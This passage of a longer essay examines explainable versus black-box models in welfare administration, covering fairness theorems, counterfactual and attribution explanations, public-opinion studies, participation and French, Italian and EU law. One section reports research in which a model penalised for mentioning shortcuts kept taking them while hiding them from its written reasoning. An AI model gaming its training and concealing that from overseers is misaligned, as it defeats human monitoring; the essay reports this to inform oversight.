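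But reading a file and predicting from it are different tasks. There is a definite answer to whether a landlord's letter says the rent went up in May. Predicting whether the tenant will hide income next year is uncertain, and the same noise affects a language model's prediction as any other model's. The office could therefore use a language model to fill in a form with the date of the move, the employer and the hours worked, quoting the file for each entry, and then apply a simple rule to the form. Mara could check every entry against its quotation and understand the rule.

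The manhole project did something similar with older tools. Its raw data included trouble tickets that dispatchers had typed, and the most accurate models were short ones that used a few meaningful facts. Current language models, which came much later, might find more in the tickets. A form also leaves out anything it has no line for, such as the brother who pays part of Mara's rent in some months. An office can check how much accuracy this loses by running a language model on the complete files and comparing the two sets of results.

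### A theorem against simplicity

Some people prefer simple rules because they expect them to be fairer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that under certain assumptions every simple rule leaves room for improvement in both merit and fairness. Their model describes an office that ranks applicants and admits them from the top. Each applicant has a list of facts x and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. The function f gives each applicant's true merit. They assume that:

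- Group membership makes no difference to merit once the facts are known, so f(x, A) = f(x, D).
- Group D is disadvantaged in a specific sense: if f(x) > f(x′), the ratio of A to D applicants is higher among people with facts x than among people with facts x′.
- Different sets of applicants don't have the same average merit by coincidence.
- A simple rule sorts people by some of the facts, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a cell that cell's average merit. At least one cell mixes people of different merit.

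The theorem is that for every such rule there is another, possibly a complicated one, that does at least as well on both the average merit of the people admitted and the share of them who come from group D, however many people the office admits. For some number of places, the other rule does strictly better on both.

Suppose a city has 120 apprenticeships and 200 applicants, 100 each from groups A and D. Only work samples show merit, and 60 applicants from group A and 30 from group D have strong ones. To keep things simple, the city ignores the samples and draws lots. The table compares the average results of this lottery with those of three other rules.

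| Rule | Strong applicants admitted | Group D applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots | 54 | 60 |
| Admit strong D applicants first, then draw lots | 62 | 67 |
| Admit all strong applicants first, then draw lots | 90 | 49 |
| Ignore the samples and admit group A first | 66 | 20 |

The second rule beats the lottery on both measures, as the theorem predicts. The last rule illustrates another of their results. A city that looks at the samples learns nothing more from an applicant's group, but a city that ignores them can get stronger apprentices by favouring group A. Simplifying the rule therefore creates a reason to discriminate.

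In this example, the city can improve on both counts only by treating people with equally good samples differently depending on their group, for instance by admitting strong applicants from group D before strong ones from group A. If it ranks everyone by work sample alone, it admits fewer people from group D than the lottery would. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow rules to use group membership, partly to repair the harm that simplifying does, but a benefits office may not be allowed to rank people by nationality or ethnic origin. The theorem also assumes that true merit is known, and it doesn't show how large the improvement is.

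A more general version of the theorem covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives people of different merit the same score, set at their true average. Black boxes can do this too, since learning methods often treat different people alike to avoid reading too much into small samples. The theorem is a good reason to ask what a points table leaves out, but it doesn't show that the tree model would treat disadvantaged applicants better.

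### Counterfactual explanations can all be true and still disagree

If the office keeps the tree model, it has to explain the model's results afterwards. Let f(x) now stand for the score the model gives to file x, and t for the office's threshold of 0.80. A counterfactual explanation is an altered file x′ that would have escaped the flag. A program usually looks for the altered file that is closest to the real one:

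minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ t

Here d measures how different the two files are, and somebody has to choose how to calculate it. Under the published points score, Mara would have avoided investigation if any one of three facts had been different: her income gap, her recent move or her missing payslip. All three explanations are true, and each changes a single fact, so they tie if d counts changed facts. If d instead measures the effort each change would take, supplying the payslip probably gives the smallest d.

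In Rudin's lending example, a bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she would have qualified if she had paid off $5,000 of debt and raised her savings by half, or if she had a job that paid $500 more a week. The most useful explanation is the one she can most easily act on, but the bank doesn't know which that is, and she may not know until she tries.

A counterfactual that someone has checked by rerunning the model is true, but it shows only that one change would have been enough to alter the result. This helps a person who wants a different result next time. It doesn't show that the named fact was the main reason for the decision, or that the model should have counted it.

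### Dividing the blame between facts

Another way to explain a score is feature attribution, which gives each fact a share of the result. For a weighted sum this is exact. If the weight on fact j is w, Mara's value is x and the average applicant's value is m, the fact contributes

w × (x − m)

and the contributions plus a baseline add up to her score. Eisenberg and colleagues explain their predictions this way.

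A black box has no such weights, so other programs estimate how much each fact contributed to the score. LIME, one of the best known, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's file, records how the score changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Another, SHAP, adds facts to a file in different orders and averages how much each one changes the score. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) warns that neither necessarily reflects how the model works.

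Even exact calculations can conflict. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.85 to people who have both a recent move and an income gap, as Mara does, and 0.20 to everyone else.

- Remove either fact from her file and the score drops by 0.65, so each seems to account for the whole increase.
- Add either fact alone to a file with neither and nothing happens, so neither seems to matter.
- Average over both orders, as SHAP does, and each fact gets 0.325.

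All of these are calculated correctly, but a letter saying that her move contributed 0.325 would hide the most useful fact, that the move alone was harmless.

An approximation can also include a fact the model never used. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a weighted sum to COMPAS scores, included race among the facts, and concluded that the scores depended on it. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a formula that uses race can approximate one that doesn't. COMPAS may not have used race directly, although its scores could still harm Black defendants more.

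More generally, she argues that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so any simpler account must be wrong somewhere. If the account matches the model for 90% of people, Mara can't tell whether she is among the other 10%. This is a strong objection to using one simplified account for everybody, but a short explanation of a single case needn't be false. A model might consist of several hundred rules of the form "investigate if A and B are both true". The office would only need to show Mara one rule that applied to her. That rule would be a complete and true reason, even though nobody could take in the whole list.

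Using a model people can read doesn't settle every conflict either. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that equally good models can differ greatly in the facts they rely on and in what they predict for a given person. One model might flag Mara because she moved, while another with the same error rate doesn't flag her. Her move is the true reason the first model flagged her, but the office still has to explain why it chose that model. It could make the outcome less arbitrary by running several good models and having an official review any case on which they disagree.

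### Are a language model's stated reasons its real ones?

The office's language model wrote Mara a readable paragraph about deposits in her bank account. Many such models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an official might treat this text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains evidence that a model's written reasoning can be a poor record of what it did. During training, models sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high mark without doing the task properly. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts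 in its solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

The run was not used for any model that Google released, or to decide benefit claims. At the end, the model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts. But a public office could easily repeat the mistake by training a model not to mention nationality in its reasons. The model might then keep using nationality without mentioning it.

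A model's written reasoning may also become less informative as the technology changes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. The more a model reasons this way, the less of its reasoning an official may be able to read.

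The office can still test the stated reasons, as Caputo suggests. It could take 200 files that were flagged with unexplained deposits as the stated reason, remove the deposits and run each file several times, because the answers can vary. The deposits were usually decisive if the model now flags only 20 of the files, but not if it still flags 150. The office should also add similar deposits to files that the model had passed. To answer Mara's question, it would have to run the test on her file, and even then it would learn only whether the deposits made a difference, not whether something else did too.

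### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

A true explanation can still fail to help people notice errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw how the model worked and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw how a model with just two inputs worked were better at guessing what it would predict. But participants who saw how a model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

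In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school test questions with advice from an AI. People who also saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did no better than those who got the advice alone.

The participants in both experiments were more like caseworkers than residents, because they had no private knowledge of the apartments or the reviews. Mara knows when she moved and which job she gave up, so an explanation with the wrong date might convince her caseworker and still be obviously false to her. The manhole project is an informal example of the same advantage. The power company's engineers knew the network, and their comments on readable models helped the researchers find faults in the data. These results are a reason to send explanations to the people who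 know the facts rather than count on an official to catch errors by reading them.

### Checking the letter against the law

Residents rarely know the law as well as they know their own circumstances. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, propose letting a computer check whether the reason in a benefits letter is one the law allows. They built a system for CalFresh, California's food-assistance program, that works in four steps:

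1. A language model translates the program's written rules into logical statements, each with a reference to its source.
2. It translates the reason in the agency's letter into the same form.
3. The system adds the facts of the case, such as income and household size.
4. A solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it names the rules involved.

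In one case, San Diego County had ended a person's benefits because of excess income. The person lived alone and had a recorded gross income of $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082, so the solver found the letter consistent. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the stated reason, the solver found a contradiction and pointed to the income rule.

They did the same with 50 appeal cases, checking each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. The solver was correct about 98% of the time. It was worse at naming the rules involved, scoring 0.83 for citizenship and 0.51 for income on a scale where 1 is perfect.

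Reversing the outcome creates an obvious contradiction, such as saying that someone qualifies because she earns too much, which few agencies would write. A more realistic test would use letters with mistakes agencies do make, such as applying an outdated limit or leaving out an exemption. The facts in these tests also came from appeal hearing records. Before an appeal, the system might have only the agency's own figures, so a Robodebt letter that presented an averaged income as real earnings could have passed.

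The checker would be most useful for letters that refuse or end benefits, because the law sets conditions that the reason has to meet. It can't show whether the agency's software based its decision on the stated reason. If the tree model ended Mara's support because she had moved, and the letter cited her income of 1,600 and the limit of 1,500, the letter would still pass the check. She would at least have a lawful reason that she could dispute with her payslips. For the flag that sends her to an investigator, the office may have no legal condition to check the letter against.

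## What residents choose when asked, and what a say in the design changes

What residents want should partly determine whether Mara's office gives up some accuracy so that she can follow its reasons. People's answers about this trade-off vary with the kind of decision and how researchers ask the question.

### Thirty-six jurors and three systems

In February 2019, two citizens' juries met in Manchester and Coventry to consider whether AI should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people who hear witnesses, discuss a policy question and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. The organisers picked 18 people for each jury from 451 applicants, aiming to match the population of England. The jurors sat for five days and received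 £500 each.

They chose between three systems. System A could explain every step but was less accurate than human experts. System B was as accurate as the experts, and people could learn which facts mattered to it but not how. System C was more accurate than the experts and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Use | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation, most accurate |
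|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

System C won 86% and 92% of the votes in the two health scenarios, but only 25% in recruitment and 22% in criminal justice.

Only system A clearly meets the restriction, and it never won a majority, so support for the restriction outside medicine is weaker than it looks. Even in criminal justice, 21 of the 36 jurors chose a system that nobody could fully trace. Most jurors wanted some explanation there, but fewer than half would accept below-expert accuracy to get a complete one.

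The jurors' reasons help explain the pattern. On kidney allocation, one group noted that "when you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". A patient who is repeatedly passed over might want to know more. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was one best person for the job, so accuracy mattered less to them, and they thought rejected applicants could learn from feedback. In criminal justice, many distrusted the data and thought an explanation could help an offender change. Others hoped AI would correct the biases of individual officers.

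The organisers invented the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the votes can't show what jurors would give up with a real system. Jurors also heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, but in the other two scenarios they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, and not from a job applicant or a defendant. The juries were small, and two that heard the same evidence on recruitment voted differently. The Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B.

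Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a right to an explanation in every case may go against what citizens want. The votes on the stroke and kidney cases support that, but they are little help in deciding whether a city should grant that right in benefits cases.

### Wanting reasons and giving them up

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. In the first, people rated how important it was that an AI could be explained, even if it was accurate, in 20 uses. Parole decisions ranked near the top and organising photos at the bottom. Whether the AI decided or only advised made no clear difference to the ratings. A restriction that covered only automated decisions would therefore miss many cases in which people say they want an explanation.

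The researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of the resource in five cases, including vaccine allocation and hiring. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the resource was scarce.

In the later studies, people had to use a slider to choose between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when stakes were high and resources scarce, the same situations in which they had most wanted explanations.

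The preference for accuracy was slight, however. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) from the middle of the slider. Nussberger and colleagues call the effects of stakes and scarcity in that study "extremely small". The slider also favoured accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well anyone can explain it. In the juries, by contrast, the explainable system was only somewhat worse than an expert.

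### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies seem to conflict. Nussberger and colleagues found that people favour accuracy more as the stakes rise, although the jurors wanted explanations most in criminal justice, where a mistake can mean years in prison. But none of Nussberger's slider questions was about criminal justice. The studies overlap only on hiring, where they roughly agree. Most jurors chose the middle system for hiring, and the rest preferred accuracy by nine votes to seven.

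The juries suggest that stakes alone don't predict what people will choose, since strokes and crime are both serious. It may matter more whether there is a right answer. Doctors can usually find out whether a patient has had a stroke, but nobody can say as definitely who deserved a job. It may also matter whether people can act on the reasons they are given.

Neither team asked about welfare. Rent support involves high stakes and a limited budget, so the slider studies suggest people would lean slightly towards accuracy. The jurors' reasons suggest they would treat two kinds of decision differently. Whether Mara earns less than 1,500 has a right answer, but a simple rule can find it, so requiring an explanation would sacrifice little accuracy. The flag for investigation is more like the criminal justice scenario, because it predicts misconduct from records shaped by past investigators' habits,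 and Mara could answer the suspicion if she knew the grounds. Jurors would therefore probably want reasons for the flag, but this is a guess, because no one has yet asked a jury that includes claimants.

### Claimants and everyone else

Claimants need to be on such a jury because other people misjudge what claimants want. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the US and the UK about speed and accuracy rather than explanations. In one version, an official would take eight weeks to decide a claim, while an AI would be up to six weeks faster but wrongly reject more people.

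The average American accepted a loss of about 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved, and the average Briton about 5 points. But in both countries, claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. A third study, in which people chose between two AI programs, suggests why. Claimants cared about wrong rejections almost as much as other people did, but gave speed only about half as much weight, even though they are the ones who wait.

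When the researchers asked claimants and non-claimants to answer as the other group would, non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI. In the UK study, non-claimants made this error even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses, and knowing a claimant or having claimed before didn't clearly help. Claimants in that study predicted non-claimants' answers well.

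The differences are modest, and many claimants accepted AI when the gains were large enough. But the differences still matter for an office that relies on a general survey, because claimants were only a fifth of the representative American sample. In the UK, telling people that a claimant could appeal to a human official had no detectable effect on their preferences, so an office can't assume that adding a right of appeal will make claimants more willing to accept AI.

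### Explanations that reassure

Several recent experiments show that giving people reasons makes decisions more acceptable to them, but some found that even poor reasons have this effect.

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) gave 4,250 people in Germany official decisions to read, such as a letter refusing a child a place in daycare. Some letters gave no reasons. Others cited "the applicable regulations", gave a general rule, or gave a general rule and something about the individual case. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the perceived fairness of the decision on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter without reasons.

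| What the letter added | Official decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The rule and what would have changed the outcome | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The rule and the reason in this case | 0.82 | 1.22 |

People rated computers as less fair than officials, but explaining the reasons in the individual case cut that gap from about 0.6 points to 0.2. This is good evidence that people value a reason in their own case more than the kind of general rule they might find in an algorithm register or a published policy.

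The result is less reassuring for anyone who wants explanations to protect people, because mentioning regulations helped even though it gave readers no information. Even the best daycare letter said only that the centres the mother had chosen had no places left. It didn't say why other children had got those places, which she would need to know to challenge the refusal. The experiment also didn't vary whether the decision was correct, so it can't show whether readers would have noticed an incorrect one.

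Other experiments had similar results. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) tested a mock version of a Dutch police system on two samples of 717 and 1,005 people. Any explanation raised trust, and in the first test it also made people more likely to follow the system's recommendation. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed they could get an explanation, even if they never read it. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. A link marked "How we decided" could have that effect on Mara even if she never clicked it.

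The gains can be small. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) found only modest increases in people's willingness to let algorithms decide in France, Germany and Italy, and privacy worries remained. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI barely changed people's trust. Their existing views of government, AI and privacy predicted their answers better. In *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), 46 people read an explanation of a contact-tracing app, and those who understood it better were no more likely to trust it. The sample is small, but the result fits the suspicion that explanations often work by showing goodwill rather than by informing people.

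Telling people that a government AI system is opaque can reduce their trust in government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,201 people in the UK short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare and bail. Reading about the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, although people also felt less in control. When the text added that the system was opaque, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the feeling of having lost control rose from 4.14 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Warnings that the state would come to depend on AI, or that people couldn't challenge it, had effects of about the same size, so people may have been reacting to bad news in general. The warning about opacity also mentioned data privacy. Still, an office that wants to be popular has a reason to describe the benefits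 of its tree model and leave out the drawbacks.

### Would people accept a wrong decision?

None of these experiments measured how many people object when they receive a wrong decision about their own lives. The closest evidence is about people who use a system's advice. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 other people to choose likely crime locations with an AI's help. An explanation that combined text and pictures raised the officers' trust but didn't improve their decisions. No kind of explanation helped people trust the system when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. Only about three officers saw each of the four versions, so the result for officers is very uncertain.

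A benefits office should judge its refusal letters by whether they help wrongly refused people appeal, rather than by whether they increase trust. Suppose 20 of every 100 people appeal when a refusal gives no reasons, whether the refusal is right or wrong. A friendly but empty letter might cut this to 10 in both groups. A true and specific letter might also cut it to 10 among people who were rightly refused, but raise it to 40 among those who were wrongly refused, because they can see the mistake. Both letters could score well in a survey, but only the second helps people with a good case. The office could test this by sending each person one of the two letters at random and having staff recheck a sample of refusals from each group, including those of people who didn't appeal.

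### Who takes part, and with what power

In surveys and juries, people are asked about systems that others have designed. Residents can also take part in the design, and then it matters which residents take part and what they can decide.

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) drew on American programs for poor neighbourhoods, in which officials often invited residents to meetings and then did what they wanted anyway. She ranked participation on eight rungs. On the lowest two, officials manipulate people or try to cure them of their complaints. On the middle three, they inform people, consult them or let them give advice. Residents can compel officials to act only on the top three, which run from partnership to full citizen control. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop Smart Check, and the city rejected the advice. The council belongs on the middle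 rungs, as does Boston's survey about school hours.

Archon Fung's *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006) separates three questions that Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation combines: who takes part, how they talk and decide, and how much authority they have. Fung doesn't think more authority is always better, since a small unelected group may give good advice but govern poorly.

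The British juries did well on the first two questions because their members resembled the population and had five days to learn and argue. They had no authority, though their findings informed official UK guidance on explaining AI decisions. But a jury that resembles the population can include too few of the people a decision affects. If one resident in 20 receives rent support, a jury of 18 will have about one member who does. Non-claimants predict claimants' views badly, so the other 17 can't be relied on to speak for her. The city could reserve half the seats for claimants, or it could hold a separate vote among a panel of claimants and publish both results.

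### A food charity's algorithm

*WeBuildAI*, a 2019 paper by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes an allocation system over which affected people had real influence. The researchers worked with an American charity that collects surplus food and sends volunteers to deliver it. Someone has to choose which organisation gets each donation. Sending it to the nearest one saves the volunteer a long drive, but other neighbourhoods may need the food more.

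Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of their own views, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For every donation, each model ranked the organisations as a vote on its owner's behalf, and the system turned the ranks into points.

Suppose three voters rank three food banks, and a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1. The volunteer ranks them Hill, Mill, Dock, because Hill is nearest. The recipients' representative ranks them Dock, Mill, Hill, because Dock serves the poorest area. The staff member ranks them Mill, Dock, Hill. Mill gets 4 points, Dock 3 and Hill 2, so the food goes to Mill, although two of the three voters put another food bank first.

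Lee and colleagues found that taking part made the process seem fairer to participants and taught them more about algorithms. The method also distributed food more fairly, and building it exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. This is encouraging, but the charity was an easier setting than a benefits office. Everyone wanted the food to reach people who needed it, nobody was suspected of fraud, and a food bank that missed one donation could get the next.

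### Steering without following

People at Dock can see why the food went to Mill without understanding how the volunteer's model learned its ranking, because the points are simple even if the models behind them are complex. More generally, people can steer a system they can't follow if they can choose its aims and then see whether it meets them. For example, a claimants' panel could demand that the tree model wrongly flag no group more than 1.2 times as often as another, and an auditor could check that without tracing how the model scored anyone.

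People can also be satisfied with a method they only partly understand. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a budget-sharing rule that participants helped to design. Most accepted it as fair, though they didn't always understand the details. One said, "I didn't fully understand the algorithm behind it", but felt that a lot of thought had gone into it. That trust may be reasonable, but a participant might feel the same way if a careful process had produced a bad rule.

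People who steer a system by its results can only demand limits on harms they have thought of. If Amsterdam's council had seen only error rates, it might not have thought to ask whether the model used people's year of birth. Its members would also have depended on whoever calculated the rates and chose the groups, and Pamuk objects to this dependence on experts. So a panel needs to see the inputs and the results, and needs its own expert to explain them, even if nobody can trace how the inputs lead to the results.

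### Can a majority vote for a black box?

Suppose a city holds a fair vote and most residents choose the tree model. The argument that this settles the matter is short:

1. The restriction exists for residents' benefit.
2. Residents who understand the choice would rather have fewer mistakes than reasons they can follow.
3. So a city that imposes the restriction anyway is overruling the people it claims to protect.

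The argument works well for kidney transplants, where 33 of 36 jurors agreed and any juror might one day need one. It works less well when most voters will never be subject to the system. Suppose a town has 800 non-claimants and 200 claimants, and 440 non-claimants and 70 claimants vote for the model. The model wins with 51% of the vote, although 65% of claimants voted against it.

Defenders of the vote can reply that claimants would be safer with the model too. If it makes fewer mistakes than the best readable model, someone who doesn't yet know how her own case will turn out has a reason to prefer it. This argument could persuade even Mara before she applies, but it assumes that everyone runs the same risk. People with irregular pay may have no reason to prefer the model if the mistakes fall mostly on them, so the office should publish error rates for each group before the vote.

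People who lose a vote may still accept the result if the process treats them with respect, which political scientists call losers' consent. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a way to encourage it among 181 online participants in *AI and Collective Decisions*. An AI interviewer had recorded people's experiences of topics such as low pay and hiring. Some participants could explore where others stood on a proposal and hear them describe their experiences. All participants faced decisions that went against their stated views, but those who had explored these accounts saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more. They weren't consistently more willing to engage with people they disagreed with.

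The participants lost only a vote about a policy, whereas a claimant who loses her rent support because of a model's mistake loses money she was entitled to. Hearing why her neighbours preferred the model may help her accept the policy, but it gives her no reason to accept the mistake. The right to a hearing that Citron defends exists partly to protect people like her from what suits everybody else, so a majority can't give it up on her behalf.

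Residents can vote for the model and still support hearings. Nobody asked the jurors who chose the unexplained system whether patients should lose the chance to have a doctor look again. A city could use the model for the first decision and promise anyone refused a fresh decision by an official, who would work from their payslips without seeing the model's score. Mara would then have reasons she could follow for the final decision, and the residents who voted for accuracy would keep most of what they wanted. The office would have to pay her in the meantime, and residents should vote on that cost too.

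## What existing laws require, and how far officials comply

If a city let a model make the first decision and promised anyone refused a fresh review by an official, it would be doing roughly what French law already requires. Other laws require less. Some give people a right to an explanation that agencies can easily avoid providing, and others only require agencies to list the systems they use.

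### France comes closest to the restriction

In 1978 France banned public bodies from leaving decisions about people entirely to computers, and in 2018 parliament made a broad exception for administrative decisions. Senators challenged the exception before the Constitutional Council, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution. They argued that some systems rewrite their own rules as they learn, so an agency might not know which rule it had applied.

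In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel let the law stand but set limits. It held that an agency must control its system well enough to explain "en détail et sous une forme intelligible" (in detail and in an intelligible form) how the system handled a person's case. It concluded that no agency may base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the agency checks and approves the changes.

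Suppose the rent office's tree model retrained itself every night on the latest investigations and ended people's support with no official involved. A recent move might add 0.05 to someone's score on Monday and 0.09 by Thursday. If Mara complained, the office couldn't tell her which version had ended her support. The French ruling bars such a system, but it doesn't expressly bar a model that staff retrain once a year and test before use, even if nobody can trace its results. The office would still have to explain in detail how the model had treated Mara, which may be impossible if it has several hundred trees. The duty to explain therefore probably rules out more systems than the ban the Council derived from it.

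The Council also relied on three other conditions for fully automated decisions:

- The agency must say that it used an algorithm and describe its main features on request. If a legally protected secret prevents this, the algorithm can't decide alone.
- An official who hears an appeal can't rely on the algorithm alone.
- The system can't use sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

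The first condition would stop the office from basing a decision solely on a secret points table. The third condition matters a great deal in welfare, because many files mention a disability.

French law also covers decisions in which an algorithm only helped. If the person asks, the agency must tell her how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where the data came from, what operations it carried out, and which factors it applied to her, including any weights they carried. The office could easily do this for the points table but would struggle with the tree model. The Defender of Rights is an independent body that protects people's rights in their dealings with public services. Its report *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) cites a legal expert who doubts that anyone can state the exact weights in a learned model. The report suggests that this duty may limit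 the use of such models even when an official makes the decision.

Suppliers' trade secrets are probably less of an obstacle in France than they were for Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. According to Lanna's *France* (2026), French public authorities design most of their own systems, including those that calculate benefits and taxes, but often buy security systems from companies.

But the duties do not override other protected secrets, including those concerning the prevention of offences. The family benefits fund uses a model to score claimants for the risk of error and fraud. When someone requested the formula, Cada, the commission on access to public documents, sided with the fund because releasing it would reveal whom inspectors target. Cada supported releasing the variables in models the fund had stopped using. A claimant like Mara could therefore learn which variables the fund used in the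 past, but not why the current model selected her.

### Italy's teachers and the rule behind the formula

In judgment 2270 of April 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled in favour of teachers who had challenged an algorithm the education ministry used to place new hires around the country. The teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. The court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, so the ministry had to accompany the formula with an explanation that citizens and judges could read as a legal rule.

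In judgment 8472 that December, the court set out three principles. People must be able to find out that an algorithm took part in a decision and understand its logic, a human must be able to check and overturn the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate. The court also rejected suppliers' claims to secrecy, reasoning that a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that such power requires.

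A teacher's placement depends on everyone else's, just as each Boston school's start time depended on the other schools'. But if the ministry fills posts in order of rank, each teacher can check whether anyone ranked below her got the post she wanted, without following the whole calculation. Boston's timetable didn't rank anyone, so the Italian standard would have given parents there much less to check.

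### What counts as an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both companies and public bodies. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. The leading case on what this means began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

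The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that customers can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The firm might instead say how far different data would have changed the result. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Under a similar rule, the company behind COMPAS would have had to show its weights to someone outside the company.

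The words "actually applied" matter most for black-box models, because an after-the-fact explanation of Mara's score only approximates what the model did. The Court mentions counterfactual explanations with approval, but a counterfactual describes one effect of the procedure, so it may not count as describing the procedure itself.

The Court was dealing with a company that wouldn't explain its method, rather than a method that nobody can explain. If later courts read the ruling strictly, the duty to explain would in effect limit public administration to decisions citizens can follow, at least where those decisions are automated.

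### The official who signs the letter

These GDPR rights depend on a decision being "based solely on automated processing". If an official makes the final decision, the right to know the system's logic generally doesn't apply. An agency could therefore easily avoid explaining that logic by having an official approve whatever the system proposes.

The Court of Justice had already narrowed this gap in a 2023 German credit case. A bank had refused a loan using a score calculated by another company. The Court held that where the bank draws strongly on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Without that reading, the customer could have faced a bank that couldn't explain the score and a scoring company that hadn't formally decided anything. The Defender of Rights asks whether the same reasoning applies to the French family benefits scores.

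It might well apply to Mara's flag if the office investigates everyone above 0.80 and the official only signs the letters. If the official reads each file and drops 60 of the 200 flags, the office has a much better case that a person decided. The French Council of State, which advises the government and is the highest administrative court, treats a very high approval rate as a warning sign. But a careful official would also approve most of a very good model's suggestions, so the rate alone can't establish whether a person decided.

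The Defender of Rights suggests another test, taken from the legal scholar Liane Huttner. A decision would count as automated if the system's output was clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision. "Investigate Mara" would meet that test, but "Mara's income records disagree" would not, because someone must still decide what to do. The test doesn't require anyone to judge how much thought an official gave the case. However, an office could avoid it by redesigning its software to report only the discrepancy and leaving staff to draw the obvious conclusion.

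### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when an official makes the decision. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system and significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that help decide who gets, keeps or loses essential public benefits.

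This requires less than the restriction would. The office could tell Mara that a score had put her on the investigators' list and that her income gap was the main element, without showing how the model reached 0.83. The Defender of Rights also points out that the Act doesn't define "meaningful".

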